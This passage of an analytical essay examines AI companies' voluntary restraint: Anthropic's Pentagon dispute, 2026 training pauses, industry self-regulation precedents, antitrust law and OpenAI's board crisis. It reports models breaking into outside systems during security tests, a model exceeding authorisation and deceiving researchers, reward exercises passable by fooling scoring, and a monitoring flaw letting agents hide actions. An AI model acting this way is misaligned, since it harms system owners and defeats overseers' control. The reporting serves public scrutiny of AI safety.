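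Google's pledge not to build weapons had lasted nearly seven years, which is long for a technology company. Pressure from staff helped create it, and rivals that wanted defence contracts did not match it. Hassabis and Manyika had a serious argument for ending it, since a democracy whose best engineers refuse all military work could lose to a dictatorship whose engineers have no choice. But that argument only supports doing some military work, and Google could have accepted defensive projects while keeping narrower bans. A promise to weigh benefits against risks is also much harder for outsiders to check than a promise not to build weapons.

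### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the two sides negotiated over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop both limits and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic was willing to do other military work, so the dispute concerned only those two uses.

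In February 2026, after Amodei refused to give way, President Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The label is meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. It does more than cancel a contract, because it also stops other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

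The government had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

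On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might alter the model to block military tasks the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

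The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in defence work. The appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and Judge Lin's decision against the parallel designation was still in force when the appeals court ruled. Anthropic said at the time that it was considering further review.

The government's case is partly about democratic accountability. Voters choose a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations, and even people who share the company's views on surveillance can reasonably worry about that. A different chief executive might refuse to let the army use a model to defend an ally, or might threaten to change the software during a war. Karpf's objection to letting the leading AI company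 set the industry's pace comes from the same concern about private power.

One reply is that declining to sell something is different from deciding national policy, since the government remained free to buy from another company or build its own system. Amodei also argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Allowing "all lawful purposes" might therefore permit surveillance that legislators never considered. His argument about weapons was partly technical. He said current models weren't reliable enough to choose targets without a person involved, and a manufacturer is well placed to know that about its own product.

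The objection is convincing against a supplier that hides its restrictions or changes them after delivery, but much weaker against one that states them before signing, because elected officials can then decide whether to accept the terms. Henderson made a similar distinction in her dissent, but the majority read the law as covering even a well-meaning supplier if its restrictions could make its product unreliable for military work. Even if the Pentagon was right to reject the terms, it could have ended the contract and hired another supplier without blacklisting the company.

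This case is the best evidence here that a frontier company will accept a real loss for an ethical reason. Anthropic refused before any abuse had been proven, knowing it could lose a large customer. All the outside pressure was against refusing. By the time of the appeals ruling, Anthropic had held its position for at least seven months. It may have gained some goodwill among customers and job candidates, but it could hardly have counted on that to outweigh the federal government's anger.

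The refusal did less to limit what the military could do with AI. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, very soon after the break. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI also accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", so whether OpenAI matched Anthropic's restraint depends on how much the agreement's limits add to existing law. Other companies have probably also noticed the penalty. In the worked example, a blacklisting lowers the payoff for holding back alone, which was already only 1.

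### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to deal with models that had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents involving Claude models, which happened because an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of a Claude model.

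Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table also includes OpenAI's second pause, in September, and the delay Anthropic announced in November.

| Company | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Resumed on 28 August |
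| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of its models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training exercises | Most resumed by 31 August, after several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after another incident in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Due to begin in January 2027 |

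In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also wrote that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them, which makes the claim easier to believe. That cost lasts as long as the monitoring does, whereas a pause costs OpenAI nothing further once it ends. But the slowdown was far from total. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

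OpenAI's safety framework seems to have made some difference. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI had restarted its largest run.

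Anthropic's response was narrower. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the company briefly halted both internal and outside tests. It also rebuilt its training system after finding problems in more than 10% of the exercises, including some that a model could pass by fooling the scoring without doing the task. It moved about 150 product engineers, who would otherwise have been building things to sell, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some of the paused exercises were still waiting for human review or further changes at the end of August.

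According to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic had previously said that it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety rules. Its summer pause came about six months after it gave up its general promise to pause, so a company can evidently stop without having promised to. Promises could still be useful, because they are meant to make a company stop before its models enter other people's computers, and both companies stopped only after that had happened.

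No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses, but both companies were under some pressure. Dey notes that both were in talks with European regulators and that the US government was completing a system of voluntary cybersecurity tests. The companies also had self-interested reasons to stop, since a model that escapes from its test environment could damage its maker's systems too. Their pauses overlapped, apparently because they had similar accidents, and each company chose its own terms.

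OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Before resuming on 1 October, the company cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was better than restarting on a fixed date, because OpenAI tested its defences first. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence If Humanity Cannot Control It* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had paused despite losing ground to competitors, though the pause lasted less than a month, which limits how much ground it can have lost.

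Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but on 22 October they said they had not verified this.

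OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because it came before the model reached the public. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authorisation and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing. OpenAI still gave up a model that was better at working without human help, which customers would have wanted. But it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that same month, so it had plenty to sell.

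OpenAI also didn't give up the improvement for long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Customers got an improved Astra roughly two to seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned. OpenAI said the documents the new model produced followed users' directions more closely, and that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Neither claim is about the fault that had stopped the earlier release. To know whether OpenAI met its condition, outsiders would need to see how often each version went beyond its authorisation on the same tasks.

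### How well companies keep their voluntary promises

Individual cases can mislead because a company's most dramatic decisions attract the most attention. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides a broader measure, covering sixteen companies that had agreed to eight commitments the White House drew up in 2023, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The paper divides each commitment into specific actions and scores the companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

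The 16 companies scored just over half on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. All six are members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it.

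A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may have protected its weights well and published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company that writes good reports, meanwhile, can score highly without being especially safe. The researchers complain that the commitments were vague and that the White House set up no way to monitor them. Two years later, the public still couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of them, which is a good reason not to rely on such promises. Most of the commitments also required fairly little sacrifice. None required a company to let a rival overtake it, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a company would behave when restraint meant giving up a lot.

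The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company did better than a D on its plans for controlling AI that surpasses people. The institute wants much tighter limits on AI, so its standards may be stricter than other graders', but that doesn't explain the gap between the top three companies and the rest. The grades were given before Anthropic weakened its promise and before the pauses of 2026.

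## Agreements among companies to hold back together

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause its most advanced work if other companies near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a market leader was offering to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors did too.

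Such an agreement makes each company's restraint conditional on the others' restraint, so no company has to hold back alone. It needs a rule clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach, a way to detect breaches, and a penalty for them.

How much the penalty matters depends on h, the loss a company expects from releasing. If h is 1 in the worked example, a company gets 6 by breaking a promise that its rival keeps and 5 by keeping it, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 1. If half of all breaches come to light, the penalty must be above 2, and if only one in ten does, above 10. If h is 3, the companies are in an assurance game. A company whose rival keeps the promise does better by keeping it too, even without a penalty, so each company mainly needs to know that the other is waiting. Inspectors with no power to punish could therefore be enough for companies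 that are already worried, but probably not for companies that aren't.

### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public lost trust in chemical companies, including those that had nothing to do with the plant. In 1988 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required companies to take part as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice in areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Each company assessed its own progress, no outsider had to check the result, and the association had no working system of sanctions.

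In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care improved their environmental performance faster than non-members. They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Because large plants and some lines of business pollute more, they compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and sector. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Members' emissions did fall over the period, but so did those of other firms, so the association could have pointed to real progress that its programme had not caused.

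A comparison like this can mislead if the firms that join differ from the rest, for instance because they expect trouble over pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. That difference equals roughly four years of reductions at the average plant, which was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

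The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, estimating that the programme had cut them by about two-thirds at members' plants. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, they will find it easier to keep a joint promise about models that damage the companies' own systems than one about harm to strangers.

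From the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required each member to have its management system certified by independent auditors. That made breaches easier to see and gave the association firmer grounds for expelling a member. But these auditors mainly check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, and a company can pass while still polluting heavily. The data in both pollution studies end before certification began, so they can't show whether certification solved the problem.

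### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies built a much stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees studied its first decade or so in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

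INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every 18 months to two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, spends about two weeks watching people work and then grades the plant. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of all the companies at a private meeting, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face peers whose businesses that plant endangers. Rees thought this peer pressure was central to INPO's influence.

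The companies also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer required them to belong to INPO, and later took INPO's grades into account in setting premiums. Federal law makes every reactor operator contribute if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's own insurance, so each operator has a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

INPO also had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Rees describes the case of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left.

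Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two a year by the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules over the same years. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so outsiders have to trust that it is strict.

Like nuclear operators, AI companies share a common fate, at least in part. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the breach of Hugging Face had happened to it. The frontier companies are also few, and their engineers are well qualified to inspect each other's work.

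But the nuclear companies of the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, often as monopolies, and could show a competitor's engineer around without losing customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. AI companies also have no common insurer that relies on inspection grades, and no US AI regulator has a power comparable to the power to close a reactor. Their standards are also less settled. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), both the companies and outside evaluators say the science of testing is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

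### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum supports safety research and develops common practices. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. Sharing helps because a criminal blocked by one company may try another. But the forum does not inspect its members or publish grades for them, and they have not agreed to hold back any model.

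The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point, and to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

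Several signatories missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft. The summit's hosts could only complain. The more serious weakness was that each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. A cautious company and a reckless one could both keep the promise while releasing very different models, and either could later rewrite its thresholds. The commitments probably encouraged more companies to write safety frameworks, which at least gives critics something to hold them to.

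### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei's September essay went beyond both arrangements by addressing the speed of AI development. He proposed three steps: each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He argued that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without the companies losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead.

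Altman had already said in the summer that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a July letter, staff at several companies had asked for a coordinated slowdown. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed versions of Amodei's proposal within hours. But a rival made a specific promise only about the evaluators. Outlook India notes that Musk's reply, "Dario is right", did not commit him to any policy.

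Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a different objection to Amodei's approach at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He took Amodei to believe that AI was so dangerous that only a few companies should build it, and he replied that safe development should happen in the open, where others can check it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing AI companies and would lose from a slowdown, so there is reason to look for support for Huang's view elsewhere. But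 he had a point about secrecy, because outsiders can't tell whether a few companies that make a private agreement are reducing danger or protecting their position. Openness also carries a risk, since a company cannot take back a dangerous model once it has published the weights.

A limit on speed would also be hard to check. Amodei compared his idea to the arms-control talks of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, replies that satellites could count missiles, but nobody watching a data centre from the street could tell whether its computers were building a better model or giving people cooking advice. A cap on the computing power used for research would be easier to measure, but Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around such limits. The proposal therefore depends on people inside the companies who can see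 what the computers are doing.

### Have the companies admitted the evaluators?

Anthropic has largely kept its promise, though so far with only one organisation. Reuters reported on 15 October, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information from their reports, but it cannot veto their findings, and METR can say publicly that a deletion went too far.

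METR has also separated the team from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to material such as unreleased models and training data. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that this falls well short of an employee's access. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR will examine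 bad behaviour in one large training run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators.

These assessments could still find something important. Apollo, for instance, will look for signs that OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers, and OpenAI can't remove a finding from the report just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also describes the agreements as a first phase. But it presented them as fulfilling the September White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

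OpenAI had also fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

The evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such arrangements in an open letter. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (The American Conservative) points out that one of its funders, Open Philanthropy,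 was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties will make it easier to dismiss a favourable report from METR, though they don't show that its work is biased.

Even an independent evaluator can do little more than publish its findings. Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The Peach Bottom case supports his objection. But publication does put some pressure on a company, especially one that sells itself as safe, and in an assurance game a company mostly needs honest information about its rival.

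### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal, in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
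- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- make an independent committee of its board responsible for oversight and for seeing that the company fixes any problems

They also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The accord brought in Meta and xAI, which had scored poorly for safety, as well as a chip supplier that had been sceptical of Amodei. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

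None of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI or specifies when it must stop. A company can choose its own "external auditor", which could have far less access than METR has at Anthropic. The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and characterised the approach as corporate "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The accord resembles Responsible Care after it introduced certification more than it does INPO, and it doesn't yet have a trade association that can expel companies.

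It will also be hard to tell what difference the accord makes. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said it wasn't clear whether companies would have taken the same measures without the White House commitments of 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators before they signed the new accord, so the best test is whether Meta, Google and xAI now admit evaluators with similar access.

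### Why competition law stands in the way

The companies could write a stricter agreement among themselves, but their lawyers might advise against it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement of this kind, since rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

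Even if a court did weigh benefits against harm, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected the defence, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public better. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company that wrongly counted on this could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government had promised not to.

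The risk depends heavily on the kind of agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other companies should pause work on similar models until someone finds a fix. The last three rows of the table follow Felstead's analysis of different versions of their plan.

| What the companies do | Legal risk in the US | Reason |
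|---|---|---|
| Share security threats or test each other's models | Usually low | Each stays free to release what it likes |
| Each decides alone to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can order a pause | Moderate | One company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| They promise each other to pause | High | A court may see a plain limit on output |

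OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken the safest of these steps. In August 2025 they published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Felstead notes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work but would also be good evidence that the companies have an illegal agreement.

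Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly forbids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement to slow AI would be meant to protect the public, but rivals would still be agreeing to hold back technology.

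Article 101 allows an exception when an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used it to let makers of washing machines jointly stop selling their least efficient models. AI companies would have a harder case because they would need to show that a pause prevents a disaster that has never happened.

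### Exemptions and the case against them

For antitrust reasons, Amodei wants the US government to "mediate or at least enable" discussions among the companies, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). In Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that they lead the field and can do so without permission or a cartel.

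Sacks is right that no antitrust law stops one company from waiting, and two companies may lawfully make similar decisions if they make them separately. His argument is weaker on the consequences of waiting alone, because a company that does so gets the worst payoff in the worked example, and an agreement is meant to remove that risk. Open signalling between rivals also carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to suggest a truce in a price war.

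The suspicion of a cartel deserves more weight. Training a new model is very expensive, so if the leading companies all delayed their next models, they would save money and sell their current ones for longer, whether or not they used the time to make AI safer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and suggest another way to structure talks on safety. A broad exemption would be dangerous because companies could discuss prices or customers in the same meetings. A narrower one could cover only a defined danger, require a government official at the meetings and expire after a year or two.

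The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection. It makes courts weigh the benefits of registered joint research and limits damages, but Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, consider this protection only partial. The Act was designed for companies that want to do research together, so it is poorly suited to agreements to do less research. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance saying they would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety work. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind private plaintiffs.

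Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop at defined levels of danger, because obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would also bind companies that refuse to join an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that regulating all the American frontier companies was the most effective way to slow down. In November he proposed that Congress require outside audits and let the authorities block the training or release of a model that doesn't meet safety standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

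## Boards, ownership rules and ethics teams inside the company

Until Congress passes such a law, the people best placed to stop a frontier company are its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and overrule managers' decisions about a model. Company law determines whether they may do this for ethical reasons. Whether they later have to reverse a decision depends on how much the company needs the people who oppose it.

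### What the law lets directors do

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit instead of their own. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies, directors of an ordinary company owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before they decide and act in good faith for the company's benefit, which Delaware courts generally take to mean the long-run value of its shares.

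This doesn't oblige directors to always pick the most profitable option. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a legitimate decision if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest and acted in good faith. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued over its president's refusal to install lights for night games. The president allegedly refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. The Illinois court dismissed the case, partly because a declining neighbourhood could also hurt the team. A board could more easily defend delaying a dangerous AI model, since an accident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits.

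Directors get into legal trouble mainly when they say that shareholders' interests don't count. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had adopted to defend against eBay, a minority shareholder. The founders said they were protecting a culture of public service. The court held that directors of an ordinary company can't adopt a policy that openly aims not to increase its value for shareholders.

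Directors can also be liable for not paying attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's directors might face a similar claim if they had no way to learn about dangerous behaviour in its models. But a board that receives the warnings, discusses them and releases the model anyway would probably not be liable on these grounds.

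The law therefore permits considerable restraint but requires very little. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with companies that adopt AI, describes the duty to act in a company's best interests as flexible but rarely enforced. A director who votes against a profitable release runs a greater risk of being replaced by shareholders than of being held liable in court.

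Public benefit corporation status makes caution easier to defend, because directors have a duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose and do not have to justify every sacrifice by its effect on the share price. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has used this freedom to warn investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurts near-term shareholder value.

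The status does much less to restrain directors who don't want to be careful. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $88.91 closing price in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), about 22,500 Anthropic shares would be enough. Such a case would be hard to win, because directors meet the duty if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment could approve their decision. Someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares can't bring the case.

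### OpenAI's nonprofit and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's original design gave shareholders no control. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money for computing power. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times what they put in for the first investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, including the choice of chief executive. The board also chose its own members, so investors and employees with financial stakes couldn't vote for directors. Its duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation.

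By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its six-member board. Three members worked at the company. They were Altman, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside.

On Friday 17 November, those four dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft heard about the dismissal just before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she soon joined other executives in trying to bring Altman back. After talks failed over the weekend, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

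Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

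No court overturned the dismissal, and the board kept its legal power to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make hundreds of researchers work for the person it chose. Leaving a job is usually hard, but Microsoft had made it easy by offering them new ones. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give way, because a board that refused might have kept control of a company with almost no staff while the same people did similar work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit to supervise them.

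The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. That doesn't show they signed for the money. Many admired Altman, many were angry at the lack of an explanation, and it must have been awkward to refuse once most colleagues had signed. But employees who own shares lose money when a board's decision lowers the company's value, however good its reasons. Staff can be a strong force for restraint, but in this case they helped remove board members who were responsible for restraining the company.

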